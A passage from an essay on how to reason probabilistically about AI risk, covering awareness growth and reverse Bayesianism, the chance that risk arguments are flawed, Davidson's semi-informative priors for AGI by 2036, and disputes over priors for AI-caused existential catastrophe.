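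Chakravartty (2016) replies that this argument is close to an older one, that successful theories of the past turned out to be false and so present ones probably will too. He thinks scientific realists can answer both by believing only selected parts of a theory. That reply works best in a mature science, where some parts of older theories have survived several changes. Theories of superintelligence have no comparable history to select from.

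Some arguments about AI reach a conclusion by ruling out the known alternatives. For example, some people argue that AI cannot cause extinction because every route anyone has described faces an obstacle, while others argue that catastrophe is almost certain because every proposed safety method has a flaw. Neither argument accounts for routes or methods that nobody has described yet, and there could be many of them in such a young field.

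Bayes' rule can't be used to assign a probability to a hypothesis someone has just thought of, because that hypothesis has no prior to multiply. The economists Karni and Vierø propose "reverse Bayesianism", in which she lowers the probabilities of the old hypotheses to make room for the new one but keeps the ratios between them the same. Someone who gave two theories 60 and 40 percent, and now gives a third 25 percent, would lower the first two to 45 and 30. The philosopher John Earman considered taking the new theory's share from the catch-all and leaving the other theories' probabilities unchanged. He was dissatisfied with this, partly because later theories would get smaller and smaller shares.

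Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that keeping the ratios is often wrong. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less probable relative to friendship, and changing the ratio seems perfectly rational.

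Defenders of the rule could divide this into two steps, in which the person first becomes aware of the party hypothesis, with all ratios unchanged, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second step is unmotivated, since nothing new happens between the two. Similarly, suppose someone puts the odds of AGI before 2035 at 1 to 4 and has never considered that AI systems might speed up AI research. Once she thinks of this possibility, she has a reason to raise those odds, even before she looks for evidence that it is happening.

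Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all makes sense. To define "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including the ones she cannot describe. They don't rule out using catch-alls, but they deny that rationality clearly requires it.

Later work has not produced an agreed replacement for reverse Bayesianism. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results, and Schipper (2025) shows that even a slight lack of confidence in one's prior can lead to apparent violations of the rule. According to *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence. Two people who hear a new scenario for an AI takeover may therefore change their probabilities by quite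 different amounts without either making a mistake.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk usually depends on one main argument, and the argument may contain an error that its author has missed. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

A report that calculates the risk of a catastrophe gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a probability of one in 1,000 in that case, the total probability is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

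A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the analysis would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it calculated.

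An estimate based on plentiful data can still depend on a doubtful model. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a statistical pattern from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone. The result is a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extrapolation adds another seven. A slight downward bend in the fitted line could make the estimate 1,000 times smaller.

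According to Ord and colleagues, correcting for the chance that an argument is unsound hardly matters for moderate estimates, where it might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent. That is true if arguments rarely fail, but arguments about superintelligence have been tested far less than collider physics, and a reader could reasonably give even a good one a 30 percent chance of being unsound. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). A reader who gives his argument a 70 percent chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 10 percent, should end at 72 percent (0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). If she instead gave a 70 percent chance of being sound to an argument that the risk is 0.1 percent, she would end at about 3 percent.

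The 10 percent has to come from outside the formula. "The argument is unsound" is itself a catch-all hypothesis, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely disaster would be if it were true, even for a particle collider. They advise looking for further independent arguments, because several are less likely to all be unsound than a single one is.

### Reasoning inside a theory one does not hold

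Listing a hypothesis does not help a person update if they do not know what it predicts. Max H's first condition in *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* is that a person be able to assume a hypothesis is true and work out what follows. They must understand the imagined world well enough to predict how their beliefs would respond to further observations in it. He thinks this is probably harder than passing an "Ideological Turing Test", which requires explaining an opponent's view so well that people who hold it would take one for a supporter.

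A commenter on the essay remarks that working out what a theory implies is simply what clear thinking requires. That seems right, but numbers make it easy to miss when someone has skipped this step, because anyone can write down a likelihood of 0.3 for a theory without doing it.

The complaint that Yudkowsky has failed to update on language models shows why this matters. To illustrate how people should spell out such an update, Max H contrasts a projection in which an unaligned AI quickly develops molecular nanotechnology with one from a list of disagreements by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a more gradual transition. Both projections are about systems much more capable than GPT-4, the leading language model when the essay appeared. Neither implies anything about language models without an assumption about how they relate to those systems.

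Different assumptions can produce very different updates. Suppose the evidence is several years in which AI improved smoothly as companies built larger models, and the gradual theory gave this a probability of 0.8. People might read the older theory in two ways:

- AI capability comes in sudden jumps at every stage. Smooth progress then had a probability of perhaps 0.1.
- The sudden jump comes only when AI can do AI research better than people can, and earlier progress may well be smooth. Smooth progress then had a probability of perhaps 0.7.

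If the theory predicts jumps at every stage, the likelihood ratio in favour of the gradual theory is 8, and someone who began with even odds should become 89 percent confident in the gradual theory. If it predicts only a late jump, the ratio is about 1.1, and the same person should become 53 percent confident. A critic and a defender of Yudkowsky can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether he should have changed his mind.

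The defender cannot choose the late-jump reading just because progress turned out to be smooth. If the late-jump theory assigned smooth progress a probability of 0.7, it left only 0.3 for everything else. Years of sudden jumps would have favoured it over the gradual theory by a factor of 1.5, compared with 4.5 for the theory of jumps at every stage. Critics face the same restriction. They need to show, preferably from dated statements, that the theory's supporters expected jumps in this period.

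Max H observes that people generally don't agree on a description of past events in AI, let alone on a theory that fits them. For example, they can disagree about whether progress has been smooth. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 looks like a jump, but an average over many tests can rise steadily even when individual scores jump.

He traces part of the quarrel to a deeper disagreement about what would resolve it. Some people think the facts are still uncertain, and that anyone who follows current research closely can see the answer a little earlier than other people. Others think their opponents are confused about the nature of the problem, and that a good explanation could remove much of the confusion now. The first group will treat each new model as evidence, while the second may think it has little to do with the question.

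A reply under the essay compares two ways of making progress. People can look for predictions on which they differ and bet on them, which keeps the discussion tied to reality but draws attention to whatever is easy to test. Or they can explore why they disagree, which is broader but can turn into unproductive introspection. Theories that differ mainly about superhuman systems may agree on the questions that are easy to test this year.

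### How well experts know the theories

Field's survey gives some idea of how many AI experts could reason using the theories of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded, about 10 percent. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Field asked them how well they knew several concepts from the safety literature.

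| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to keep evaluating and controlling AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
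| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Only 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which does not match the detailed results.) Instrumental convergence is central to the argument that AI systems would resist human control, so many respondents probably could not have stated that argument's predictions, at least in its own terms.

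Respondents who were more familiar with the research tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Beliefs also clustered, with some experts seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

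The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Much of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, at most about ten people, who were unusually familiar with the concepts and unusually concerned.

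Recognising a term is also a poor measure of understanding. Although most respondents did not know "instrumental convergence", 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Forty-three percent were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard concept in machine learning. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine-learning methods than the other respondents. If unfamiliarity keeps sceptics from working out what theories of AI risk predict, some safety researchers may have the same problem with their critics' theories.

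Field also tested whether reading one of four short passages would change participants' minds. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants' concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics merely lack information. However, the passages took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to learn to reason with an unfamiliar theory.

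## Prior probabilities for when AGI arrives

Even someone who knows exactly what each theory of AI predicts needs a probability for each theory before looking at the evidence. Coherence permits almost any starting probability for AGI by 2036. The most explicit attempt to defend a particular one is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

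Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference at which AI research began. Once a year she learns how many researchers the field has, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability she should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. Strictly speaking, her answer is a posterior, because it takes 64 years of failure into account, but it can serve as a prior when updating on everything else people know about AI.

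### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed that every value of that probability from 0 to 1 was initially equally likely. The answer is (N + 1) / (N + 2). Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then taking the fraction of successes, gives the same number.

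With AGI all the real trials have been failures, so after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (n + 2). There were 64 such years from 1957 to 2020, which makes the chance for 2021 1/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. AGI by 2036 therefore has a probability of about 20 percent, which is also Davidson's figure.

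Davidson doesn't accept Laplace's rule. It gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, so with one-year trials starting in 1956, it would have given AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years. That figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83 percent with two-year trials and rising to 99 percent with one-month trials. Davidson compares the rule to a person who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another month, even though she already knew that most buildings last far longer. Similarly, people in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

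### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the trials but replaces the 50 percent with an input f, the first-trial probability. A second input, v, determines how quickly failures lower that probability. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v / (v/f + n)

He calls v the number of virtual successes, after the imaginary success in Laplace's rule. That rule is the case f = 1/2 and v = 1. The other two inputs, the date from which to count failures and the definition of a trial, together determine n.

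Take yearly trials from 1957, v = 1 and f = 1/300, which is Davidson's central value. After 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1 / (300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is 363/364 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Davidson's own table has the same number. In general, with v = 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is

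m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

A yearly chance of 1 in 300 is hard to judge by intuition, but its implications are easier to think about. With v = 1, it implies a 25 percent chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research and a 50 percent chance within 299 years.

The 64 failures lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who arrives at a very low probability for 2036 must therefore have started with a low f, and can't justify that probability by pointing to the decades of failure. The failures do limit the probability to at most 20 percent, whatever the value of f, given yearly trials, v = 1 and a start in 1956.

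The choice of v expresses how sure a person is of f. Suppose several people start with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and then see 50 failures. The chance falls to 1 in 600 if v is 0.1, to 1 in 150 if v is 1, and to 1 in 105 if v is 10. A very low v suits someone who thinks AGI must be either very easy or very hard, while a high v suits someone who has many similar projects to go by. Davidson finds values between 0.5 and 1 most reasonable. With f = 1/300, raising v from 0.5 to 1 changes the result only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent.

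The start date also matters little when f is low. Davidson considers counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. This raises the probability from 4.2 percent to 4.8. One could also count from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since society began. The probability is then 0.2 percent, but only if a year of prehistory counts as much as a year of modern research. If years are weighted by technological progress instead, everything before 1956 amounts to about 140 modern years, and the probability is 3.1 percent.

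### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of research effort because the field has grown so much. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

To set f for these trials, he assumes that 1/300 per year would be right for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. He puts the growth of AI research at about 11 percent a year, so each year of it counts as about 2.5 years at the slower rate (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5). The 64 failures become about 159, the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 / (300 + 159 + 39), or 8 percent.

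His third definition is a 1 percent increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far. Using it requires forecasting spending and guessing how much computation matters relative to research. If one doubling of research is worth five doublings of computation, the result is 7 percent when the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million and 13 percent when it costs $100 billion. Davidson also tries versions based on the computation that a human brain performs in 30 years or that animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. Most of these give higher numbers, and his average is 15 percent.

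The $100 million forecast was conservative, as intended. The largest training run in 2020, for the language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million, and spending on such runs had grown more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018. At that pace, spending would have passed $100 million within three years. Anyone who uses this version today should replace the forecast with what companies have spent.

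| Definition of a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f and a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gives each definition an initial weight of 30 percent and the possibility that AGI can't be built 10 percent. He then updates these weights on the failures, which lowers the weight most for rules that gave early success a high probability. For example, with yearly trials and v = 1, the probability of 64 failures is 12 percent if f is 1/10, 61 percent if it is 1/100 and 94 percent if it is 1/1000. Equal initial weights on these three values of f would become 7, 36 and 56 percent.

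The resulting central estimate is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent. Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by about 2044 and puts the median after 2100. It also mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is his result for 2036 with yearly trials. Using 4 percent as f in the formula would give a 15 percent chance by 2036.

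### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chooses f by looking at four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect and can supply a base rate.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 as a conservative estimate, 1/50 as an optimistic one | Most informative |
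| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300, since few will arrive in any decade | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130, if there have been two | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170, the yearly chance that someone resolves an open one | Least informative |

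The reference classes with the best data are the ones that least resemble AGI. Researchers have counted how long mathematical conjectures stay open, for example, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The class that Davidson considers most relevant has 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, this median implies an f of about 1/76 and a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But the list could include only fields that reached their goals. Davidson's conservative estimate of 1/300 is partly an attempt to correct for this, but the data don't determine how large the correction should be.

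Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Most of those ambitions remain unfulfilled, so a person who thinks AGI belongs with them will want a much lower f. Davidson calls all four of his arguments fairly weak and thinks a reader could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Starting from an f of 1/300, changing f by that factor gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 1.6 and 8.9 percent.

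Priors based on reference classes this broad also can't distinguish between definitions of AGI. Davidson admits that his judgments might not change if the definition became slightly easier or harder to meet. But the two definitions in Grace and colleagues' survey led to dates 69 years apart, and a prior of this kind doesn't help in choosing between those dates.

Davidson suggests testing his method on the past by listing what people in 1920 thought would be the great developments of the century and checking whether the method would have given calibrated forecasts. He proposes this as future work, so the method has no track record on such historical cases.

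### Is AI research a series of trials?

Critics in an online discussion of the model rejected its basic assumption of a constant yearly chance of success. One argued that the earliest attempts at a particular invention have practically no chance, later ones hardly more, and that success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites exist. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece, for example, could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. Another participant replied that Thomas Edison found his filament by trying thousands of materials, with no better chance on each attempt than on the last. The critic answered that Edison's search was only a short final stage, nearly a century after the first prototype of an incandescent lamp.

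Davidson agrees that real research isn't a series of identical trials. He says one could choose a later start date to skip the years when success was impossible. He also builds models in which AGI requires several separate tasks, or several steps in a fixed order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI is tiny at first, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. He adjusts them to give the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years as the simple model, and finds that after 20 to 50 years their yearly chances are within a factor of two of the simple model's. For f = 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one task to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with 100. It rises because the 100-year total is fixed, so probability removed from the early years must be added to later ones.

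This works only for someone who has no idea how many tasks remain, because the models use only the fact that at least one is unfinished. If she knew that exactly three independent tasks remained, each attempted without success since 1956, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, even with Laplace's generous starting point of 1/2 for each. But someone who thinks the last prerequisites have just been met should expect the steep part of the critic's curve now, and give a probability far above 8 percent. The critic seems right about how inventions happen, but his point changes the estimate only when combined with a view about how close AGI is, which the isolated woman can't have.

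Davidson argues more generally that the formula does not depend on the trials, because it can be read as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI requires. He expects that any other reasonable distribution would change the result by less than a factor of two, provided it reflected the same assumptions about the initial difficulty, the effect of failure and the growth of the field. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive.

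An academic who reviewed the report was also uneasy about its use of a single probability measure. People would assign 50 percent to heads for both a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias, but they would be much more confident in the number for the fair coin. The reviewer preferred to keep several weighted distributions separate instead of averaging them, and to choose actions by a rule that accounts for the lack of confidence. Davidson replied that he wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that averaging is fine for anyone who maximises expected utility. Comparing decision rules would also have required him to model the available actions and their payoffs.

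The model already includes part of the information the reviewer wants, because v records how firmly a person holds her first estimate. Quoting only the 8 percent leaves that information out. The range of 1 to 18 percent is more useful, but it covers only the considerations Davidson thought of. The reviewer mentioned a government hostile to AI research, or a country that attacks a rival close to succeeding, and Davidson accepted that his report probably omits such factors.

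### What the prior leaves out, and what it is worth in 2026

By design, the prior ignores almost everything that people now argue about. GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 has no place in it, and neither do extrapolations of AI capability, experts' forecasts, or judgments about what fraction of the way to AGI researchers have come. This restriction has a purpose. A person who has already raised her prior because recent models impressed her can't then update on those models without counting them twice. (The versions based on computation are less strict, since they use estimates of the brain's computing power and of how fast one kind of algorithm improved.)

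The restriction makes the near-term probabilities too high. In January 2021 the isolated woman had to allow some chance of AGI that year, which anyone familiar with the AI of the time could have ruled out. Davidson suggests correcting this by assuming that AGI does not arrive by 2025, which lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. We now know that AGI did not arrive by 2025, at least on his demanding definition, so 4.6 percent is the better starting point today. It still depends on his old forecasts of spending and researcher numbers.

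How much this starting point matters depends on the strength of the direct evidence. With yearly trials and v = 1, there were 69 failures by the end of 2025, and 11 trials remain from 2026 to 2036. The table below shows what happens if the combined direct evidence favours AGI by 2036 by an illustrative likelihood ratio of 30 or 1,000.

| First-trial probability | Prior for AGI by 2036 | After a ratio of 30 | After a ratio of 1,000 |
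|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 24% | 91% |
| 1/300 | 2.9% | 47% | 97% |
| 1/100 | 6.1% | 66% | 98% |

With a ratio of 1,000, the choice of f would hardly matter, but with a ratio of 30, people who chose different values of f would still disagree widely. The earlier rough calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gave ratios between 1.8 and 6 in favour of a faster trend, and one can't simply multiply such ratios across a series of related models. Priors like Davidson's therefore probably still explain a good part of the disagreement about 2036.

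Davidson says that this kind of prior isn't useful where one can measure both the distance to a goal and the speed of approach, as with the number of transistors on a chip. If measured trends in AI capability showed both for AGI, a forecaster could extrapolate them instead of using a prior that starts in 1956. She would still have to defend the claim that the trend leads to AGI and say how confident she is in it.

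### When different priors converge

For disagreement about priors to disappear as evidence accumulates, everyone has to include the true hypothesis among those they consider. They also have to agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the data, and they need many observations that the hypotheses predict differently.

Estimating how common a disease is can meet all these conditions. Suppose two physicians both use v = 1, but one starts with an f of 1/2 and the other with 1/100. They screen 100,000 people and find 500 cases. Adding these cases to the one virtual success gives estimates of 501/100,002 and 501/100,100, both about 0.50 percent.

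The record of AI research narrows disagreement much less. Someone with an f of 1/100 and someone with an f of 1/1000 start with yearly chances that differ by a factor of 10. After 64 years of failure, their chances are 1/164 and 1/1064, which still differ by a factor of 6.5. It would take 8,900 years of failure to bring them within 10 percent of each other. In general, f stops mattering only when n/v is much larger than 1/f. Counting in months instead of years doesn't help, because it makes n 12 times larger but f about 12 times smaller.

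Disagreement about v lasts even longer. When n is very large, the formula is close to v/n, so a person with v = 1 will give the next year about twice the chance that a person with v = 0.5 gives it. This ratio does not move towards 1 as both chances shrink towards zero. Only successes could move it there, and the first success would be the arrival of AGI, which would end the question. Other technologies have succeeded many times, and better data about them could narrow the range for f, but only among people who agree that AGI belongs in the same class.

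## Prior probabilities for an existential catastrophe

Davidson could base a prior for AGI on how often researchers had succeeded in building other technologies they attempted. There is no similar record for existential catastrophes, because humanity has never suffered one. A prior for catastrophe from AI needs some other basis, and critics doubt that it has any.

### Past cases, models and track records

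Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability only by pointing to past cases, a model of the world that they both accept, or her own record of good forecasts. If someone announced an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking how they got the number. Narayanan and Kapoor think many people have stopped asking this about AI.

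Car insurers use past cases to estimate a driver's risk. The estimate might vary by about 20 percent depending on which earlier drivers they compare her with, which is good enough for setting a premium. A model can replace past cases when it describes a situation completely. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts, one by one, for a jewel hidden in one of them.

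Asteroid impacts are the exception among existential risks because scientists can estimate the risk by combining observed frequencies with physical calculations. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests, with some physics, to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

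Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose impacts of a certain energy happen once a century, each tenfold increase in energy makes them five times rarer, and a global collapse takes 100,000 times as much energy. Such an impact then happens once in 100 × 5^5 years, or about 310,000 years. If the factor were four or six instead of five, the answer would be about 100,000 or 780,000 years. Even an error this large in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of only about three. But titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

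AI has no such slope to extrapolate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts based on the human brain's computation to be far weaker than the estimates for asteroids. These forecasts also don't bear on whether people would lose control of the resulting system.

They argue that a forecaster's track record isn't a good reason to trust her estimate of existential risk either. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted an alien landing, we would not believe her, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to such a different task. They also argue that for very rare events, even a long record would not reveal a forecaster's errors.

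That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and AI experts, the middle half of the experts' estimates for the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models and much speculation, for example that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

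How a question is posed can affect survey answers even more than who answers it. According to titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it first gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, which is lower by a factor of 600,000 for reasons unrelated to AI. Experts' answers might vary less, but a prior taken from a survey can depend this strongly on the answer format.

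### Species, revolutions and accidents

People have proposed several reference classes for an AI catastrophe. One is the extinction of other species. Almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, which suggests a high prior, but very few die out in any given century, which suggests a low one. A narrower class would contain only species that had to share their habitat with humans, a more intelligent species. Some of those died out and others thrive. These cases show that one species can destroy another without intending to. They don't establish whether people will build anything that exceeds human intelligence by as much as humans exceed other animals, or whether a system that people design and train would compete with them as another animal does.

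Past transformations of the economy are another candidate. Humanity has survived two of them, if we count the agricultural and the industrial, but under Davidson's formula the estimate for the next one still depends heavily on the starting probability. With v = 1, someone who initially gave each transformation a 50 percent chance of ending in extinction should now give the next one 1 / (2 + 2), or 25 percent. Someone who started at 1 percent should now be at 1 / (100 + 2), or 0.98 percent, which is barely a change. The industrial revolution is more useful as a source of questions, such as how long institutions take to adapt.

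Accidents and attacks that kill many people supply far more data, but they are too small to give a reliable estimate of extinction risk. According to titotal, the exponent of the curve fitted in the earlier extrapolation from terrorist attacks varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across the seven orders of magnitude between the data and extinction, that difference changes the result by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion. AI has caused too few deaths to fit a similar curve. If someone could fit one, it would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but only for today's AI systems, not the ones people worry about.

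Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these classes is informative about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though they accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative lessons. That seems about right, although the classes may be somewhat more informative about how societies cope with a disaster once it has begun.

A reader commenting on their essay argues that it is unclear what "no mitigation" would mean for AI. We can estimate the risk from asteroids by first ignoring human activity, then asking how much a defence would help. But AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. The commenter thinks this makes probabilities useless here. A milder conclusion is that anyone giving a prior for catastrophe has to state what they assume people will do, as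 Marcus Williams did.

### Does ignorance favour a low number?

Defenders of forecasting answer that everyone in this debate makes predictions, whether or not they use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate too, but readers will interpret the word differently. Many serious risks lack a good reference class. For example, nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge which actions would make another nuclear war more likely.

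Numbers also let other people find mistakes in reasoning that a vague phrase like "very worried" would hide. One defender imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happened, she would raise her estimate of the risk to one in 1,000. These three numbers are inconsistent. Even if every catastrophe came after such an attack, the attack could raise the probability of catastrophe by at most a factor of 100 (1 / 0.01), to one in 10,000.

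The same defence cites the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade before 2023, and within days its forecasters gave 34 percent. They gave 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, when some commentators still ruled out an invasion, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept geopolitical forecasts and don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. Wars have many precedents, and troop movements gave forecasters new evidence every week, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no precedents and no comparable stream of evidence.

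Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another commenter raises a harder objection for them to answer, asking how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a sound rule about who has to argue, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

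The opposite error, setting the prior too high, is just as common. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes estimating the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a caldera-forming eruption within 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. Being unsure of a probability is no reason to place it near the middle of the scale. Most events that people could describe in detail will not happen, and they can be confident of that without knowing anything about the events.

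Whether this lesson applies to AI depends on a person's theory. A sceptic sees human extinction through AI as a very specific scenario, like the supervolcano, because many things would have to go wrong. Someone who thinks a superintelligent system would by default pursue goals that leave no room for people sees survival as the specific scenario, because researchers would have to solve a hard problem in time. Neither can appeal to ignorance to settle which description is right.

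### Holding a number and imposing it

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy. They don't object to forecasts of AI catastrophe as an academic activity, and think they may help companies and other private decision-makers. Someone who believes the risk is 10 percent can change careers because of it without having to justify the decision to anyone.

A government that restricts what others may do is in a different position because, on their account, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. The companies and users who would lose from such a ban could ask the government to justify it, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent is not a justification unless the forecaster can explain the number.

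The effect of such a policy would depend heavily on the number chosen. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development. At one in a million, the figure is 8,000. Officials may also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her 15 percent estimate as a techno-optimist's.

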